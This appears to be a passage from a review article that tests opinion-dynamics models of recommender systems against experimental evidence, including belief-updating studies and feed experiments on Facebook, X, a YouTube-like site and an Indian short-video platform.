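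A platform that combines several baselines still has to choose how much weight to give each one. Mariano and Frasca say that the weights on their penalties express the platform's "normative choices". The user in the example would return to an opinion of 0.60 without a feed. For this user, the penalty on extreme opinions pushes the recommender to show fewer supportive articles, while the penalty on departures from the no-feed opinion pushes it to show more.

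In a later version, Mariano and Frasca add a penalty for recommendations that differ from the user's current opinion. For one user and one topic, their condition for a safe design implies that this penalty can make an unsafe objective safe only if k, the weight on engagement, is smaller than q + r, the combined weight of the other penalties.

The difficulty also arises with other AI systems that can influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for. Each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

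## Whether people update and click as the equations assume

The forecasts in these models depend on two equations about the user. One updates her opinions by averaging, and the other relates her clicks to agreement. Sociologists and psychologists have tested averaging repeatedly, but mostly with other people's opinions as the input rather than headlines. The click equation comes from a theoretical model, not from data.

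### Averaging in group discussions

*How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) applies the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups that discuss questions with a true answer. *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017) explains that such groups may agree on a true or a false position, depending on who influences whom.

*Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on numerical opinions. The researchers asked 80 people in 23 small groups to plan the food for a sailing trip by choosing percentages of carbohydrate, protein and fat. Each person wrote down a preferred blend, discussed it with the group and then gave a final answer. They measured how much weight group members gave one another, so they could predict the final answers without fitting any parameters.

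The correlation between predicted and actual final answers was 0.978, but this overstates the model's accuracy. It pools the three nutrients, and the instructions put carbohydrate between 45% and 65% and the other two at 35% or less, so almost any sensible prediction would have correlated well. The correlation between predicted and actual changes of opinion, 0.829, is better evidence.

The experiment tests where opinions settle but not how fast. In the version of the model that Friedkin and colleagues used, one number per person, the self-weight w, determines everything except how she divides her attention among the others. In the notation of the recommender models, α is w, β is w(1-w) and γ is (1-w)². The memory weight β can therefore never exceed 0.25, whereas the recommender models often set it to 0.70. This difference does not affect where opinions settle.

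### Moving towards a single opinion or argument

A feed resembles a series of separate messages more than a discussion. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed 89 Dutch sociology students the opinion of one other person at a time, without arguments, and recorded 617 responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The students moved further towards opinions that were further from their own, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a slope of 0.34.

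*Quantifying the effects of social influence* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2013) also found a linear relationship when people revised factual guesses after learning about the guesses of others. *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, a conference talk by Mäs, reports the same for opinions in an online experiment. It also reports a second experiment in which social influence reduced polarisation.

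Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, studied a setting closer to that of the recommender models. They recruited 199 politically interested people in the Netherlands through Facebook advertisements and showed them screenshots of 100- to 200-word Facebook posts arguing for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. They estimated that a reader moves 21% of the way towards a post very close to her own opinion, and that this share falls steadily as the distance grows, reaching zero when the post is about 80% of the scale away.

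The table compares the average shifts implied by both sets of estimates with the model's prediction for a user who starts at her prejudice and has a content weight of 0.15. All figures are percentages of the opinion scale, and negative shifts are away from the message.

| Distance from the message | Model, γ = 0.15 | Takács and colleagues | Keijzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
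| 40 | 6 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 9 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 12 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 15 | 20.7 | -5.0 |

So a content weight of 0.15 is plausible for a text someone has just read attentively. But part of the measured shift may be noise. If a student carelessly answers 90 when her usual answer is 80, most of the opinions she then sees will be below hers, and her return to 80 will look like influence. Takács and colleagues did not compare their students with people who answered twice without seeing another opinion.

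Keijzer and colleagues made this comparison in a second study with 272 people, who read short statements by earlier participants. About a third of them saw no statement on one of the two topics. Their answers changed about as much as those of the people who did see one, so the study found no clear influence from the statements.

Averages also hide how differently people respond. In a second study by Takács and colleagues, with 100 students and 850 interactions, about 58% of responses did not change after the student saw a partner's opinion. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, had 85 people answer 20 questions before and after learning what others thought. In Starnini and colleagues' summary of the results, most people kept their answer, fewer compromised and fewer still adopted the other view. They add that the choice depended on differences in confidence,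 not on the distance between opinions.

If each user sometimes ignores an item and sometimes changes her opinion a lot, her long-run average opinion is the same as if she gave every item a small, fixed weight, provided that her response doesn't depend on the item. But if some users never change their opinions and others nearly always do, a model that gives everyone the same weights will misjudge both groups.

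### Whether opposing content pushes people away

The update rule excludes backfire, in which a message moves someone in the opposite direction. Takács and colleagues looked for backfire and found that the students who moved away from the other person's opinion were mainly those who already agreed with it. These students had almost no room to move closer, so any inconsistency in their answers counted as a move away.

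In their second study, they tried to make students dislike their partners, for example by revealing that a partner had behaved selfishly in a game. Students moved away in 8.7% of responses in this condition and 7.4% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, average liking fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the study is weak evidence about real political enemies.

Some field evidence points the other way. Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment by Bail and others (2018) in which conservatives on Twitter became more extreme after a bot exposed them to opposing content, but they judge this backfire effect "far from universal". They also describe like-minded people in the UK whose opinions became more extreme after they discussed immigration policy together. Averaging could explain that result if moderates moved towards members who were already extreme, but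 not if opinions moved beyond that of the group's most extreme member.

Keijzer and colleagues regard their evidence for backfire as weak, since it appears only when disagreement is very large. But the evidence matters for the one-user model, where every article is at one end of the scale. For a reader with an opinion of 0.30, the supportive article is 35% of the scale away and the hostile one 65%. By the Dutch estimates, the first moves her up by 0.08 and the second moves her down by only 0.05. A balanced feed would push her slightly towards the extreme, before her prejudice pulls her back, whereas in the model it makes her more moderate.

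A balanced mix of extreme articles pushes an opinion by (b - a) × opinion on average, where a is the pull of a nearby message and b is how much that pull declines over the full scale. If b exceeds a, the push is outward and backfire occurs somewhere on the scale. The estimates are 0.21 for a and 0.26 for b, with uncertainties of about 0.10 and 0.15, so they are too imprecise to show whether such a feed moderates people or radicalises them.

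The wording of a message may matter more than its position. Keijzer and colleagues wrote some posts in the moral language of the left (harm and fairness) and others in that of the right (loyalty, authority and purity). Their estimates imply that a strongly right-wing reader moves away from a post in left-wing moral language even if she agrees with its position. This effect of wording was no longer detectable a week later.

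### Estimating the three weights

A single exposure can at best be used to estimate γ. Estimating the other weights requires showing people the same position repeatedly. Suppose a user starts at her prejudice. Her first move towards position p is γ(p - x₀), and her second is β times as long, because the distance to her resting point shrinks by the factor β at each step. The ratio of the second move to the first gives β, and α is then 1 - β - γ.

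If weights are constant, a second exposure to the same person should move opinions less than the first, because β is below 1 whenever content has any weight. Takács and colleagues found that the second exposure did move opinions less, and in one condition far less. They conclude that this calls constant weights into question, but only the size of the drop could rule out constant weights.

*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 861 people, in groups of six, estimated the share of a colour in a picture or the number of objects in it. They answered once alone and twice more after seeing the others' answers. In the colour task, the median distance between a person's answer and the group's average fell from 5.5 to 4.2 and then to 3.5.

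If one person had made these moves towards a fixed average, γ would be 1.3/5.5, or 0.24, and β would be 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, leaving a little over 0.22 for α. The anchoring share would be about one half, as it is with the weights that Rossi and colleagues use in several simulations. The agreement proves little, because the two moves determine the weights exactly and leave no data to test them. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues fit the same data with a model that has no prejudice and lets the influence of others decline from round to round. A longer experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the position that people see after many rounds have passed. Anchored users would still respond, but users who were no longer open to influence would not.

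Their model predicted new answers well. With one typical pair of weights for everybody, its error was 31% lower in the colour task and 18% lower in the counting task than if it had assumed that nobody changed their answer. The researchers also secretly repeated some tasks and found that more than two thirds of the remaining error came from people's own inconsistency. But they paid participants for accuracy and excluded political questions. Other people's guesses are useful evidence about the number of objects in a picture, but it is less clear that people respond to a partisan headline in the same way.

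### How steeply clicks depend on agreement

Rossi and colleagues defend their click rule by its common-sense properties. Under this rule, users prefer the side nearer to their own opinion, interest never falls as agreement rises, supporters and opponents behave symmetrically, and complete agreement makes a click almost certain. The last is the hardest to believe. The rule also implies that a fully convinced supporter never opens an article from the other side and that everyone clicks on exactly half of a random feed.

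A more flexible version would be

chance of a click = m + s × opinion × position

where m is the user's general readiness to click and s is the effect of agreement. Rossi and colleagues set both to ½. Some evidence suggests a weaker effect. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, a shared ranking based on clicks put centrist articles first although participants' views clustered towards the extremes, which would be surprising if partisans nearly always chose their own side's most extreme article. On the other hand, Starnini and colleagues cite research on "acrophily", a tendency to form ties with people whose views are similar to one's own or more extreme. This supports the model's assumption that extreme content on a user's own side can attract her.

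The value of s does not affect the two resting points or the thresholds of the one-user model, because the recommender only compares which side has the higher click ratio. But s does affect how well the recommender learns. Suppose m is 0.05 and s is 0.01, so even a fully convinced supporter clicks on only 6% of supportive articles and 4% of hostile ones. The first click on either side then puts that side ahead. At ε = 0.05, the recommender shows an article from the other side one time in 20, and the user clicks on about one in 20 of those, so the other side's first click takes roughly 400 more articles.

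A mild supporter is almost as likely to make that first click on a hostile article as on a supportive one. So even if the link between agreement and clicks were weak, the feed would still be one-sided for long stretches, but which side it favoured would depend mostly on chance.

### What a click log cannot separate

A platform may be unable to tell from its records whether its recommender changed a user's opinion or only learned it. In the one-user model, the mild supporter's click-through rate rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as her opinion moves from 0.22 to 0.52 and the share of supportive articles in her feed rises from half to 95%. A user whose opinion had been 0.52 all along would produce the same two rates given the same change in her feed, because everyone's click-through rate on a random feed is 0.50.

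Counting clicks separately for each side helps in principle. At the start, the first user would click on 61% of supportive articles and the second on 76%. To tell these rates apart with any confidence, the platform would need about 40 supportive articles, or 80 articles in a balanced feed. At a memory weight of 0.70, an opinion moves nearly all the way to its resting point within ten articles, so a one-sided feed would have changed it long before the platform had enough data.

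Even a clear rise from 61% to 76% would not prove that her opinion had changed. The recommender may have learned which supportive articles she enjoys, such as those by a particular columnist. A platform could rule this out by choosing a small share of articles at random throughout and comparing only the clicks on those. But her clicks on the random articles might still change because she had become bored with the issue.

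The weights also can't be inferred from a user's opinion in a single feed. A user who settles at 0.52 in a feed with an average position of 0.9 could have a prejudice of 0.33 and an anchoring share of two thirds, or a prejudice of 0.14 and an anchoring share of one half. Distinguishing the two requires changing the feed. If her average opinion falls to 0.22 in a balanced feed, with an average position of 0, then a change of 0.9 in the feed has moved her by 0.30. The feed's weight, 1-η, is therefore one third, and the first explanation is right.

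This calculation needs her opinion, and clicks are only an indirect sign of it. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing and Raghavan, 2026) covers a simpler case, in which an observer sees at each step only whether each person's opinion exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper's method checks whether a Friedkin-Johnsen model with given initial opinions and degrees of stubbornness could have produced the observations, up to a small error. More than one model may pass this check. Clicks are harder to interpret because they also depend on chance and on what the recommender showed.

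Asking users directly also has problems. Starnini and colleagues report that the distribution of survey answers in Europe hardly changes from year to year, although individuals' answers often do. Lanzetti and colleagues' model shows a similar contrast between individuals and the population, but random inconsistency in people's answers would produce much the same survey pattern.

Researchers have fitted parts of the loop to data. *D-MODD* (2026) uses online data to estimate how opinions on a polarised topic drift and fluctuate, and finds regions of the scale where opinions tend to stay. The estimated drift combines all influences on users, so it does not show how much of the movement comes from recommendations.

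Keijzer and colleagues used their estimates to simulate 50 users, with personalisation meaning that users hear only from the people whose opinions are most similar to their own. Over 10,000 runs, opinions ended up closer together when users could hear from more people, because backfire was too rare to outweigh attraction. The simulation bases users' responses to messages on data, but its recommender does not learn from clicks.

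### From a single message to a long feed

The experiments give reasonable support to the update rule's assumption that people who change their minds usually move towards the view they have just seen. The sizes of the weights are much less likely to apply to real people. With α = γ = 0.15, two articles take a user halfway to her resting point. People pass over many headlines a day without reading them, and if each had this much influence, their opinions would change from minute to minute.

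A realistic content weight may be far smaller, but this alone would not make the long-run effect small. If α and γ were both 0.001, the anchoring share would still be one half and the user would end up with the same opinion, though she would need about 350 headlines to get halfway there. An experiment with a single headline would almost certainly detect no effect, since even the most distant headline would move her by only 0.1% of the scale. Such a result could not distinguish this weak influence from no influence at all.

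The long-run effect therefore depends on how strongly people return to their earlier views compared with how strongly content moves them, and short experiments hardly measure that return. Keijzer and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again after a week and found no sign of it. If anything, the estimated effect of the posts had grown, with readers moving up to about half the way towards a nearby position. This estimate comes from only 124 answers, with no comparison group at the second survey, and its uncertainty is nearly half its size. If it were right, prejudices would hold people back less than most of the models assume, and a one-sided feed could eventually move people further.

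## Experiments with real recommenders and feeds

Some researchers have changed people's feeds, on real platforms or copies of them, and compared their political attitudes with a control group's. The average effects are mostly small or undetectable. How tightly these results limit the models' parameters depends on how much each experiment changed what people saw.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

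Academics working with Meta ran several experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess and others gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one, and Nyhan and others showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. Neither experiment had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

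In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and others objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the control group may have seen less of it than usual. Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter for the more general problem that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

A chronological feed also differs from the random feed in the one-user model. It shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow, perhaps because the algorithm once recommended them. The experiments therefore compared two personalised feeds.

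### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like website with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates began with a random one. Participants then chose up to four more videos, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version.

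The researchers ran this experiment three times and recruited 7,851 people. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about the issue a week before the visit and immediately after it. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Most comparisons showed no effect of the slanted recommendations on attitudes. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further to the right than balanced ones did, and left moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. In a fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, sequences of videos that grew more extreme had no more effect than sequences that did not.

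The slanted version changed what people watched less than its name suggests. The slant follows the latest video, so it reverses whenever a user picks one from the other side. A user who picks at random has a 75% chance of choosing a video from the original side at the first choice, but only a 53% chance at the fourth. The average over the four choices is 62%, 12 percentage points higher than the 50% with balanced recommendations. Conservatives' actual choices also differed by 12 points between the two versions, and liberals' by only 6.

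With the videos at -1 and +1 and weights of α = γ = 0.15 and β = 0.70, the opinion update predicts that a user who picks at random will finish the slanted session 0.033 further towards her starting side on the 0-to-1 scale. This is about the smallest effect the experiments could detect. With the same weights, a feed with 19 of every 20 items on her side would eventually leave her 0.225 further towards that side than a random feed would. So a null result after five videos is compatible with a large long-run effect.

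The first video provides a stronger test because chance determined whether moderates saw a liberal or a conservative one. With the same weights, starting with the conservative video instead of the liberal one should move moderates to the right by about 0.10 if later recommendations are slanted, and by 0.04 if they are balanced. Liu and colleagues found a difference with slanted recommendations and no clear one with balanced recommendations. This supports averaging over a single session, though the effect may not last.

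### A random feed for most of a year

The experiment closest to the comparison in the one-user model took place in India. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the paper, with almost 200 million monthly users. From February to December 2023, the platform gave about 2 million users randomly drawn posts in their own language, while about 6 million others kept their personalised feeds. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who had chosen Hindi.

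In the first month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

In the one-user model, a personalised feed moves a user's average opinion by (1-η)(1-2ε) compared with a random feed. If 5 percentage points correspond to 5% of the opinion scale, they equal 0.10 on the scale from -1 to +1, so the survey would imply

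(1-η)(1-2ε) < 0.10

At ε = 0.05, this means that 1-η is below 0.11, so the prejudice must weigh at least eight times as much as new content. That would rule out the mild supporter's weights, which imply a shift of 0.30, and the equal weights α = γ, which imply a shift of 0.45.

This bound assumes that the feed supplies most of the user's information, which is far from true here. The average user spent about seven hours a month on the platform, roughly a tenth of the time that people in India spend on social media. If the experiment changed only a tenth of the content that influences her, the expected shift is also a tenth as large:

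0.1 × (1-η)(1-2ε) < 0.10

Every anchored user satisfies this condition, so the survey no longer limits the parameters. Politics was also the least popular subject on the platform, where people mostly looked at greetings and religious posts.

The bound also requires opinions to have settled under the random feed and to have stayed there until the researcher measured them. Ten months is probably long enough for opinions to settle, but the attitude comparison uses data from after the experiment. If personalised feeds returned in January 2024, the model implies that opinions then began to shift back. At β = 0.70, 97% of the shift caused by the random feed would vanish within ten posts. With weights as small as α = γ = 0.001, about 60% would remain after 250 posts, the number a user in the control group saw in a month.

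Finally, the average effect equals (1-η)(1-2ε) only if personalisation moves everyone in the same direction. Suppose it moves 60% of users towards +1 and 40% towards -1 by the same distance. The average effect is then a fifth of that distance, so an average below 0.10 is compatible with individual shifts of up to 0.50. If the two groups are equal, the average is zero however far people move.

Users' sharing did not change in the way the opinion update implies. Software rated posts for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. With a random feed, users saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, so they shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw. The fraction rose most among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic before the experiment. If their tastes had moved towards the milder feed, it should have fallen. The fifth whose feeds had been least toxic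 saw more toxic posts than before but did not share more.

Kalra concludes that users keep their tastes and seek out the content they like. In the models' terms, this suggests a high anchoring share. But people who spend less time on a platform may also become choosier about what they look at, which would raise the fraction of it they share even if their tastes had changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

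X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American users to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment measures the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

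Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of policy attitudes and views on current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed party identification or hostility between the parties.

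Changes in whom people follow may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of the others. When people switch the algorithm off, they keep the accounts they already follow. The resting-point formula predicts that a user's average opinion won't shift if the average position of her feed stays the same, so a null result from switching off an algorithm is weak evidence of how strongly content influences her.

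Following an account is slower feedback than clicking, and the follow remains after the algorithm that prompted it is switched off. The founding models don't include this kind of feedback, because their feeds depend only on the recommender. However, people who chose the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a desire for control.

An effect this large is hard to explain by averaging unless these new follows matter a great deal. If conservative posts count as +1, liberal posts as -1 and all others as 0, the average position of the algorithmic feed is only about 0.02 higher than that of the chronological feed, because it contains 2.9 percentage points more conservative posts and 1.0 points more liberal ones. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, the measured shift of 0.12 standard deviations is 0.06. In the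 model, an opinion can never move further than the average position of the feed.

The new follows could close this gap. After the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. If the share rose as much in the feeds they actually saw, and the added posts replaced neutral ones, the average position of the posts they saw rose by 0.09. The feed's weight in the final opinion, 1-η, would then be about two thirds. This estimate is very rough, because the confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

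The aggregator in the one-user model favours whichever side a user clicks on. X's algorithm instead raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for everyone else, so a shift could appear in the average. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

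Other experiments select posts by their tone instead of their position. These experiments focus on affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 degrees.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of X users without the platform's help. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no reranking in the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*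 (2024), gives these results:

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move hostile posts down | 91% fewer | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Add hostile posts from the user's own side | 23% more | -2.48 degrees | -4.79 to -0.17 |

Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant difference between the parties' supporters.

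These results can go into the same formula if warmth counts as an opinion. On a scale from -1 (cold) to +1 (warm), suppose hostile posts are at -1 and all others are at 0. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed, so removing 91% of them raises the feed's average position by 0.097. A rise of 2.11 degrees in warmth is 0.042 on the same scale, which gives 1-η = 0.44 if feelings settled within the week. The corresponding confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.84.

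For the users who saw more hostile posts, the same calculation gives 1-η = 2, which is impossible. The lower end of the confidence interval gives 0.14, so chance could explain the discrepancy. Alternatively, a hostile post from one's own side may have more influence than an average post. The founding models cannot represent this, because they give all content the same weight γ.

An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain thought the study helped reconcile earlier findings, since changing users' ideological exposure often does little while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The expert cautioned against generalising the size of the effect, because the experiment took place during a heated election campaign, involved users who already saw a lot of politics, and measured only short-term effects.

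Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger experiment of this kind. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample has 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The others got one of five alternatives:

- more posts with constructive qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
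- more such posts and fewer insults and expressions of outrage
- political posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- political posts that supporters of both parties would probably find valuable
- added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Averaged over all five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the alternatives had significant effects individually. The one that also demoted insults and outrage lowered the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news lowered it by 0.044. The experiment detected no effect on empathy, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

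Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32. The result for X suggests that real platforms can sometimes avoid the one-user model's trade-off between distortion and clicks by changing the kind of post they promote. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so longer use does not necessarily mean they liked the new feeds better.

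Stray, Baker and colleagues argue that the experiment probably measured lasting effects, since users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Several months of treatment did not have a much larger effect than the single week in the earlier experiment. This might mean that feelings settle quickly, since a slow but large change would have had much more time to build up in the longer experiment. But the two experiments promoted different posts, and the longer one could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

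### Opposite shifts that cancel out

No experiment can observe how a feed changes one particular person, since nobody can have both feeds at once. Researchers compare group averages instead, and these can miss the kind of individual movement that Lanzetti and colleagues' model predicts. How much the averages could hide depends on the design:

| Experiment | Same attitudes measured before and after? | Shifts that could cancel out |
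|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Opposite shifts among people who began with similar views |
| Kalra | No, only afterwards | Opposite shifts between any users |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes for feelings about the parties, no for policy attitudes | Shifts to the left and to the right |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Yes | Some users warming to the other party while others cool |
| Stray, Baker and colleagues | Yes | Some users becoming less hostile while others become more so |

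If a Democrat and a Republican both become more hostile to each other's party, average affective polarisation rises, but if one moves left on an issue and the other moves equally far right, the average policy attitude stays the same. An experiment could therefore find an effect on affective polarisation and none on average policy attitudes even if a feed affected both equally.

Comparing the spread of opinions in the two groups would reveal some of the hidden movement. Suppose personalised feeds move half of all users up by 0.2 and the other half down by 0.2, regardless of their initial opinions. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from, say, 0.5 to 0.54. If opinions follow a bell curve, detecting this increase reliably takes about 1,400 people in each group, which several of these experiments had. Detecting the effect of shifts of 0.1 would take about 20,000 in each.

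Users could also swap positions without changing the spread of opinions. To detect this, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the experiment and check how well their first answers predict their last in each group. Random assignment makes the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers similar in both groups, so if first answers predicted last ones less well among users with personalised feeds, the feeds must have moved individuals in different directions. The experiments that surveyed people twice have the data for this test, but their main results are differences in averages.

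### Changing a few feeds or everyone's

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of each platform's users, so participants' friends and the accounts they followed carried on as before. This makes the comparison cleaner on the Indian platform, where users rarely interact and only 1% had random feeds. But it also means the experiment cannot show what would happen if the platform gave everyone a random feed.

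In a simple network, an experiment on a few users would miss a third of the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose each person in a large population gives a weight of 0.2 to their prejudice, 0.4 to their current opinion, 0.2 to their feed and 0.2 to the average opinion of the others. If the platform changes the average position of one user's feed by 0.3, that user's opinion eventually moves by 0.10. If it changes everyone's feed by the same amount, each person's opinion eventually moves by 0.15, because the opinions of the others also move.

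For this reason, Stray, Baker and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to work better across a whole platform. They also expect politicians, journalists and other creators to write more constructive posts if the ranking rewards them. But creators could also reverse an effect, as they did in Lin and colleagues' simulations of random recommendations. A trial that changes 1% of feeds gives creators almost no reason to adapt, so it could not detect either response.
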